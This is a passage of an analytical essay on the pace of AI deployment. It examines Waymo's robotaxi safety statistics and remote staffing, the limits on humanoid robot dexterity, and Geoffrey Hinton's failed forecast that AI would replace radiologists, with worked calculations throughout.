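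Two things make the real problem easier than the example. First, a single improvement often solves many situations at once. Motional, another American developer, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests for remote help in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars got better at changing lanes and going round obstacles. (These are shares, so the total number of requests may not have fallen.) Second, a large fleet finds its remaining problems much faster than a small one, although it encounters them on public roads. Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, so it would meet a once-in-ten-million-miles situation every two or three weeks.

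### How many miles would show that the cars are safe?

Testing has the same problem as engineering, because the failures that matter most are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, worked out the numbers in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Let f be the chance of a failure in one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−fn) when f is small. To be confident to a degree C that the true rate is below f, a fleet must therefore drive this far without a failure:

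n = −ln(1 − C) / f

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, developers would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05)/f, where f is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile). A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

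At four million miles a week, Waymo needs only 69 weeks, but only if there are no deaths at all, whoever causes them. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, assuming it equals the human rate, takes (1.96/0.2)²/f, or 8.8 billion miles, which is more than forty years of driving at Waymo's pace of February 2026. It is also unclear whether miles driven with last year's software should count.

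Injuries are much more common than deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. Researchers therefore compare injury crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) did so in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 from the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and traffic volumes, matched to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types.

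Compared with human drivers, Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

These differences are large, and it would be hard to explain them all away. But the authors work for Waymo, and the human average includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. The data also end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, too few for any conclusion about fatal crashes. By May 2026 Waymo was claiming 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers over 170 million miles, but this company figure had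 not had the same review. There is good evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people on city streets, but not enough to tell whether they cause fewer deaths.

### The people who keep the cars running

Waymo's crash record belongs to the software and the staff together, because people still do several jobs that a taxi driver would do:

- **Remote assistants** answer requests from the software when it is unsure how to proceed.
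- **Customer agents** talk to passengers through the car.
- **Roadside helpers** find work through an app called Honk. Waymo pays them around $20 for a small job such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and tow-truck drivers use the same app.
- **Depot staff** clean the cars and plug them in.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. They worked from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo says the rest of the work is giving advice that the software can reject. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote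 Back Seat Operators*.

Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene, and all seven refused to tell him. Brooks reports that some believe it happens every few miles. A commentator on the website Human Progress draws the opposite conclusion from the staffing figure, arguing that 70 people could not cover 3,000 cars unless the system handled the vast majority of situations without human help.

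The staffing figure is compatible with both frequent brief requests and rare long ones, because either could require the same number of people. Seventy people on duty all week provide 11,760 hours of work, or one hour for every 340 of the four million miles driven. If the software asked for help every three miles, each assistant would get about 113 requests an hour, or one every 32 seconds. That would be relentless, but possible if most requests need only a glance and a click.

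The figure is more useful for estimating costs. Spread over 400,000 rides, it comes to less than two minutes of remote assistance per ride, while a human taxi driver has to be there for the whole journey and the wait before it. Remote assistance therefore reduces the saving on wages only slightly, however often it happens. Roadside and depot work could cost more, but Waymo has not published enough to estimate how much.

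### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A small remote staff is enough only while cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer.

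According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state regulator, this caused no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer. Cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m. and reopened most of it the next day.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number caused by the backlog. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported the stops as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis", about twice the number of cars operating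 in the area.

Staff or, in at least two cases, police and fire crews still had to retrieve cars 63 times. The authority reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a failure of the driving software. He is right that the cars could cross dark junctions, as they did thousands of times. But staff were needed because the software requested confirmation, so the operational failure is difficult to separate from the software. Brooks sees the confirmation request as a debugging feature that Waymo should have dealt with before putting so many cars on the road.

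Waymo has since given the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they send fewer requests, and has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests. These are sensible fixes for power cuts, but an earthquake could also bring down the mobile network and keep the roadside helpers at home. More generally, reliability figures from ordinary days are weak evidence of how the cars will perform on a day when they all have the same problem.

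### Off the freeways, twice

Waymo began carrying customers on freeways, the American motorways where Dickmanns's kind of driving takes place, only in November 2025, five years after its first public service on ordinary streets. Freeways were expected to be easier because they have no traffic lights, cyclists or oncoming cars. But a car that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop and call for help, while stopping on a freeway is dangerous.

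In May 2026 Waymo withdrew its taxis from all freeways after some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents. Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles for a software repair, the sixth recall of its fleet. Rides resumed on some freeways in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

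Despite the repair, three driverless Waymos entered another construction zone on 5 November, and on 6 November one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. The ban lasts until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault.

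Waymo's success rate in construction zones would be excellent in most software, but it was not good enough where people work a few feet from fast traffic. In May Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Even if all 13 incidents had happened in a single month, the cars would have failed about once in 23,000 passages, a success rate above 99.99%. Most of those passages were probably on city streets, so the success rate on freeways must have been lower.

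Flooding caused similar trouble. On 20 April an empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a stopgap, restricted where they could go when flooding was likely. Companies often deal with the long tail this way, keeping their cars away from rare situations they haven't solved, though this limits the service.

### Has anyone delivered a self-driving car?

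The companies promised cars that drive themselves within a set area and under set conditions, without anyone ready to take over. The usual technical term for this is "level 4". Brooks considers Waymo's cars somewhat short of level 4 because of the company's remote staff.

His critics reply that giving advice is not driving, and the rules support this view. California's regulations distinguish a remote driver, who performs part of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives information or advice so that a trip can continue. The international standard that defines level 4 makes the same distinction.

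Waymo's software can reject advice from remote assistants, but bad advice can still cause an error. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

The critics have the better argument about the wording, since no one at Waymo steers the cars, and the safety study would be very hard to explain if they were secretly under remote control. Brooks is more persuasive about the service. The companies promised cars that could look after themselves, and during the power cut Waymo's could not do so when too few people were available to respond. He also claims that the need for staff will hold back the business, but that depends on costs that Waymo does not publish.

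### Slow arrival, fast growth

Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 a week two years later. The industry had been badly wrong in 2017 and missed its target dates from 2018 to 2021, but anyone who assumed from those misses that progress would stay slow would also have been badly wrong by 2026.

A taxi that needs its driver for one trip in a hundred saves no wages, because the driver has to be in the car on every trip. Years of improvement therefore produced almost no business. Once failures became rare enough for one remote assistant to cover dozens of cars, each additional car could earn money without a driver, and investors had a reason to pay for thousands of them. The larger fleet then drove the miles that engineers needed to find rarer failures. Low deployment before such a threshold is poor evidence that the technology is not improving.

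The threshold also depends on the task. Waymo has crossed it on city streets in places with little snow, but not on freeways. Waymo was in 14 cities in September and would still need to more than triple that number in 2027 to reach the fifty that Brooks considers out of reach. Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit, as it did with Cruise. Under the new rules, it could bar Waymo from freeways and still let it drive on city streets.

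The delay in driverless taxis is a weaker guide to when human-level AI will arrive than it seems. Much of the delay came from the need for extreme reliability in a task where mistakes kill people. A program that writes software or drafts contracts can fail once in twenty attempts and still be worth paying for if a person can check its work faster than they could do it themselves. Where checking takes as long as doing the work, AI is like a taxi that still needs a safety driver, and saves little labour until it is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Deployment in those areas could stay low for years before rising quickly.

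## Humanoid robots and dexterous hands

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old "when it comes to perception and mobility". Brooks and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade, and researchers now call the idea Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, according to *Moravec's Paradox* (Rickard, 2023). Abstract reasoning developed recently and builds on much older sensory and motor skills. Evolution has had far longer to refine the older skills, and we are hardly aware of using them, so we underestimate how much they involve.

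Only part of the paradox still holds. Computers now transcribe speech and recognise objects in photographs, and humanoid robots can run and do backflips. Hands are the main exception. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many of the robots shown doing acrobatics in videos still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Posa (2025) writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots cannot match even a toddler's dexterity, and that the gap between abstract AI and physical skill is widening.

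The evolutionary explanation does not fit this history very well. Vision is far older than language, yet computers became good at labelling images about ten years before they became good at conversation. The supply of data may explain more, since the internet holds enormous numbers of photographs and sentences but almost no records of what fingers feel. This matters for forecasting because companies can end a shortage of data by paying for more if they know what to collect, though Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data.

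### Why Brooks thinks video is not enough

Brooks set out his case in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Humanoid companies want a machine that can take over a person's job without anyone rearranging the workplace, so by their own account it must be about as good with its hands as a person. Brooks calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". (He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers with wheels.)

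Brooks points to a long history of slow progress in robot hands. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT in 1961. The gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the usual robot hand. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none is strong and durable enough for industrial use.

Companies now hope to teach robots dexterity by example. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and do other chores. Figure, another American humanoid company, plans to train its robots on everyday first-person video. Brooks objects that a video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or what they feel. The main alternative is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the movements, but this captures only a little crude touch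 data.

The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. They come in four types, which respond to pressure at different speeds and over different areas. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force. Brooks describes a video from the Swedish laboratory of Roland Johansson in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long.

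Brooks expects the reply that learning from raw data has already beaten human engineering in speech, vision and language. He answers that engineers prepared the data carefully in all three cases:

- **Speech.** Software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs.
- **Images.** The first layers of the network look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement from cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
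- **Language.** Software breaks text into about 50,000 kinds of word fragment and turns each into a long list of numbers.

People spent a long time learning to record and reproduce sounds, pictures and words. Nobody has done this for touch. We cannot record a handshake and play it back, so we don't know which parts of the signal a learning system needs.

Brooks adds that researchers may be training robots to learn the wrong thing. Most systems learn a policy, which maps current sensor readings to the action the robot should take now. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

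Brooks's argument about the lack of touch recordings is stronger than his argument about prepared inputs. For language, as he explains, software uses statistics to choose the word fragments and learns the lists of numbers that represent them. People therefore contributed fairly little. Brooks also admits that he and most other researchers had expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use language well. A reader asked whether enough video might make up for the lack of touch. Brooks was wrong about a very similar question, so he should be less certain about this one.

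The match video is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match, with no practice using numb fingers. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and find the right object by feel. This is a good answer if the aim is to do everything human hands can do. But a robot that does far less might still be worth its cost, and the essay doesn't show that cameras would be insufficient for such a robot.

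### The danger of a falling robot

Brooks's second argument is that today's walking humanoids are unsafe to stand near. People walk with springy tendons that store energy and return it at the next step, whereas these robots have stiff legs and keep their balance with powerful motors. When a robot stumbles, the motors pump energy into the legs, and if it falls anyway, a metal limb may hit someone nearby. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. The usual emergency stop doesn't help, because a balancing robot may topple when someone cuts its power.

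Brooks warns that a full-size humanoid is a different machine from the half-size ones that many visitors have felt safe standing next to. Multiplying every length by s multiplies the volume by s³, and the mass too if the materials stay the same. A robot twice as tall therefore weighs 2³ = 8 times as much. Brooks writes that, because F = ma, the same acceleration takes eight times as much energy.

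This last step is wrong, although correcting it helps his case. The formula gives force, and energy is force multiplied by distance. The limbs of a robot twice as tall also move twice as far, so the energy grows by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16. A fall gives the same result, because the energy released is mass × gravity × height, and mass is 8 times greater and height is doubled.

| Quantity | Factor when height doubles |
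|---|---|
| Cross-section of a leg, which determines its strength | 2² = 4 |
| Mass | 2³ = 8 |
| Energy of motion at the same speed | 2³ = 8 |
| Energy released in a fall | 2⁴ = 16 |

A 57 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres when it topples releases about 57 × 9.8 × 0.9 = 500 joules. A half-size copy weighs 7 kg, drops 0.45 metres and releases about 31 joules, about a sixteenth as much. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that the danger grows roughly with the cube of the robot's weight. He presumably meant its height, because the cube of the weight would make the full-size robot 512 times as dangerous as the copy.

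In practice, designers don't scale every part of a robot equally. The American-Norwegian company 1X says its home robot, NEO, weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), about half as much as Tesla's Optimus. Brooks sees the trend towards lighter robots as a sign that companies agree with him about the danger, but he points out that a light robot cannot carry much or steady an old person getting out of bed.

A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, replied that factories already keep dangerous robots in separate work areas, and conservatively estimated that a robot safe enough to work outside them was 24 months away. Brooks answered that all timelines are conservative until they are not. Separate work areas are reasonable in a warehouse but no use in a home, and they remove much of the reason for building a robot in human shape.

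### What robots have learned without touch

The case against these doubts rests on robot foundation models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and produce the robot's movements. Developers train these models on many tasks, and often on several types of robot, hoping they will work with objects and in rooms that were not in the training data.

The American company Physical Intelligence tested this in *π0.5* (2025). It trained a model on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in some 100 homes, plus recordings from other robots and pictures and text from the web. It then took the robots to three homes absent from the training data and had them put dishes in a sink, laundry in a basket and items in a drawer. The company ran ten trials per task and gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes scored about 50%. It reports consistent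 success on jobs that took two to five minutes.

They also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104, while giving each model the same amount of training data. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one that had trained in the test rooms. A company would need a robot to work this well in unfamiliar homes before selling it to the public.

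In his essay, Brooks recommends a harder test, a list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, by Benjie Holson, a colleague at his company. For example, the robot has to hang up a shirt that has a sleeve inside out and clean peanut butter off its own hand. Holson argued in IEEE Spectrum that laundry folding happens to suit present methods, and he meant his tasks to require new ones.

Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that the company had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by further training its latest model on them. Holson told Scientific American that the robots had done almost all of his tasks, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers. He had learned on a visit that the company's robots had no force sensing.

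This is the best single piece of evidence against Brooks's argument about touch, because a sceptic chose the tasks in advance and then changed his mind. But the company trained for the tasks and ran the demonstrations itself, and a robot that completes a task on video may still fail at it most of the time. Koetsier, in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here's Why*, notes shortcuts such as a wooden block in place of dog mess. The result also fits Brooks's expectation that the useful robots of the next fifteen years will have wheels and, in many cases, two-fingered grippers.

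### Does more data produce better hands?

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, tried almost exactly what Brooks said would fail. They trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, then transferred it to a robot with two jointed hands, each with 22 degrees of freedom. The robot had three cameras and, going by the paper's description, no touch sensors. Its tasks included peeling a single card from a deck, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

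Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted human hand movements in new videos. The error L fell with the amount of video D according to this formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce an impossible negative squared error beyond about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002, so each further improvement of that size requires twice as much video as the one before. The error would reach zero at about three million hours, so the trend must flatten before then.

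A large company could record three million hours of video, since a thousand people wearing cameras at work would produce about two million hours a year. The quantity of video is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brooks's question about what the video leaves out is more serious. Even after all that video, the robots needed up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each of the main tasks. A separate test used a single robot demonstration per task or bottle, supplemented by human ones. The model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt but 0.55 at opening bottles, where it tended to lose its grip after removing the cap. A sense of touch ought to help with this kind of failure.

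Precision may be a more serious limit. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance P, the gap between the two. For a given success rate, they found that the number of demonstrations N followed this rule:

log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

Here m and n are constants, and c is the finest clearance the system can manage. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations needed rises very steeply. The fitted curves imply that 90% success takes about 28,000 demonstrations with 10 mm of clearance and more than a hundred million with 4 mm. The second number is a huge extrapolation, but many factory jobs need tolerances below one millimetre.

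The limit c depends on the equipment. When Xu and colleagues added a camera to the robot's wrist, c fell and finer work became possible. This supports Brooks's general point that better sensing can achieve what more data cannot, although the sensor that helped was another camera.

Success rates elsewhere are respectable but far below what a factory needs. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared four systems on chores such as unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded about 72% of the time, and its success rate fell by 13 or 14 percentage points with unfamiliar objects. Two others succeeded only about 13% of the time even with familiar objects. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a 92.5% success rate for a newer model on short tasks similar to those it was trained on.

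These figures come from different tasks, so they do not show how much the field improved between 2025 and 2026. *IronMind* (2026) describes robot evaluation as fragmented, with many studies using only a small set of real-robot tasks. The samples are also small. *Beyond Data Scaling* used ten trials per task, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. An independent comparison would help, and Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans to hold humanoid challenges with NIST, the American standards agency, at a conference in December 2026.

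### What humanoids do for a living

Companies are shipping more humanoids, but estimates of how many vary. The research firm Counterpoint put global shipments at over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The Chinese firms Agibot and Unitree made about three-quarters of them. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reported that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed over 40,000 from China alone. The two counts may differ in which machines they include as humanoids.

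Shipments are a poor measure of how much work humanoids do, because many of today's machines are used for dancing or for research into building better ones. Counterpoint expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, research and the production of training data as the main sources of demand over the next five years, which implies that they have not done so yet. The Chinese industry body described the factory robots as working on trial lines.

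Figure's pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina is among the best-documented factory cases, though the numbers are company claims. IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 robot hours over 11 months. They therefore loaded about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The pilot averaged about five robot hours per working day, less than one full-time employee would work. At that pace, a robot with a 92.5% success rate would fail more than five times an hour.

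Brooks compares the BMW pilot with Sawyer, a one-armed robot that did not walk, made by his previous company. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when it shut down in late 2025, 28 times as long as the entire pilot.

Agility's humanoid Digit moves cases and unloads trailers in warehouses for Amazon and the logistics firm GXO. This is a commercial deployment, but lifting boxes takes little dexterity. Agility's chief technology officer told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that the company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

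Home robots are at an earlier stage. 1X takes orders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every company's plan for home robots involved a remote human operator, and that all manipulation shown to live audiences was also teleoperated. His claim is hard to check because there seems to be no reliable public figure for how much of the work people do remotely. If a remote operator cost $10 an hour, $499 would pay for about 50 hours a month, or less than two hours a day, and leave nothing to cover the robot itself. The company would therefore lose money on the subscription unless the robots did most chores alone.

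Some of Brooks's other complaints from January already look dated, if the companies' specifications are right. He wrote that batteries lasted minutes, but 1X and Boston Dynamics both advertise four hours. He criticised Figure for relying on video alone, but its newer robot has fingertip sensors that the company says can detect a force of three grams.

### Does human-level AI need a body?

In 1948 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested that a sure way to build a thinking machine would be to replace a whole man with machinery, part by part, and let the machine roam the countryside to find things out. He decided this was too hard with the technology of the time. Brooks has spent his career on a version of the same idea, that intelligence depends on having a body in the world.

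Large language models are a problem for the view that AI needs a body to reach human level, because they write programs and solve Olympiad mathematics problems without having touched anything. They may still lack some understanding that only physical experience provides, but a sceptic who says so should name a task at a computer that they will be unable to learn, rather than a physical task such as handling shirts or bottle caps.

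How much robot hands matter to the date of AGI depends on whether the definition includes physical skill, as Brooks's did in 2018. The AI Impacts surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include plumbing and nursing, so high-level machine intelligence cannot arrive before good robot hands do. Slow progress with hands is nearly irrelevant to a purely cognitive AGI.

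Such an AGI could speed the arrival of physical AGI by designing better sensors and writing control software, but people would still have to run the robots for thousands of hours to find out what breaks. Brooks's argument is a good reason to expect a delay between the two, probably of years, but the results from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA make a forecast of several decades harder to defend than when he wrote his essay.

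## The forecast that AI would replace radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The scans are digital images, so software could read them without needing a body. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years", a hedge that many retellings omit.

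The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that machines would take over diagnosis, which was a question about his own field. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals work, and he was no expert on either.

Within days, Keith Dreyer, who ran radiology computing at Massachusetts General Hospital, made a different forecast. He said that AI would augment radiologists and not make them obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). He was speaking to a meeting of radiologists, who wanted to hear this, but so far he has been right.

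Hinton has since corrected himself, though not always in the same way. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports an email in which he said that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This account is a little generous to himself, because advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only as a claim about the whole job. He was franker in June 2026, when he called the forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said his idea of a radiologist had come from a former student who did not much like people and spent his days interpreting scans. He had also not foreseen that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks he underestimated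 the time by a factor of about three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031.

### More software and more radiologists

The first impressive software appeared quickly. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies followed with hundreds of products. According to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared 1,164 AI devices for radiology by the end of March 2026, about three-quarters of all the medical AI it had cleared.

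FDA clearance does not require much evidence that a product helps patients. Of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list, 1,376 came through a streamlined route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. On this route, a maker mainly has to show that its product performs as well as one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that MIT researchers found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for only 0.3% of the radiology tools, or about three products.

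Meanwhile, hospitals kept hiring. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's speech, to more than 400. It is an unusually successful employer, so national figures are a better guide. American hospitals offered 1,129 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98% of the latter, going by the table in AuntMinnie (2026). Mousa writes that vacancy rates were at a record high in 2025. (The shortage of 600 staff in the San Francisco area that Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes is of the technologists who operate the scanners, which is a different job.)

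Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives $571,000. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so much of the increase was inflation unless Mousa's figure is already adjusted for it. But applications from young doctors for the main group of radiology training places fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026, according to RT Medical (2026). Fear of AI may be one reason, but the application figures alone are not enough to establish this.

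### Why good test results did not replace doctors

Models are often less accurate at a new hospital, by up to 20 percentage points according to Mousa. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently. Developers also tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data, although radiologists have to read those too. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers stated the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Each new customer therefore has to check the model again on its own patients.

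Even a well-tested tool can disappoint once doctors depend on it. In 1998 the FDA approved an early kind of computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for its use in 2001, and radiologists earned $7 more per scan with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancers. In a separate trial with 20 specialists, doctors without the computer's prompts found 68% of the cancers, while doctors with them found barely half. Many seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the image was clear.

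This history only partly fits the idea that implementation is the bottleneck. The software spread through most of a large health system in about twelve years, much faster than Brooks's time scales would suggest, because doctors were paid to use it. But it didn't work very well, so slow adoption of today's tools may be partly a sensible response to weak evidence that they work.

Another problem is that most products look for a single finding in a single type of scan, such as nodules in a chest CT. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Combining many products would not replace a radiologist either, because their false alarms accumulate and someone has to decide which ones matter. Suppose a hospital runs fifty products on every scan, and each correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. If their mistakes are independent, the chance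 that a healthy patient gets at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

That person also carries the legal risk. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and Mousa quotes standard insurance contracts that cover only interpretations a licensed doctor has reviewed. Insurers fear software more than a careless doctor because one fault could harm thousands of patients. A radiologist who is liable for the result will want to check it, which uses up much of the time the software saved. In MedicalBrief, Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compares such tools to backseat drivers. He would rather let the machine drive, but only if it were extremely accurate.

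The rules surely slow adoption, since a company needs new approval when it retrains a model, and some hospital managers think they are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, which disputes his claim. But assistive tools were already legal, so the rules do not explain why only 48% of radiologists were using any AI in 2024, by one estimate Mousa cites, or why only 19% of respondents trying it out in a 2025 survey reported a high degree of success.

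### How much of the job is reading scans?

A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and deciding which scans a patient needed. If this other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, the earlier formula for speeding up part of a technology's development also gives the time a radiologist needs per scan.

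| Share of the day spent reading | Effect of AI on reading | Time per scan, compared with before | Growth in scans that would keep staff numbers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | Twice as fast | 82% | 22% |
| 36% | Instant | 64% | 56% |
| 90% | Twice as fast | 55% | 82% |
| 90% | Instant | 10% | 900% |

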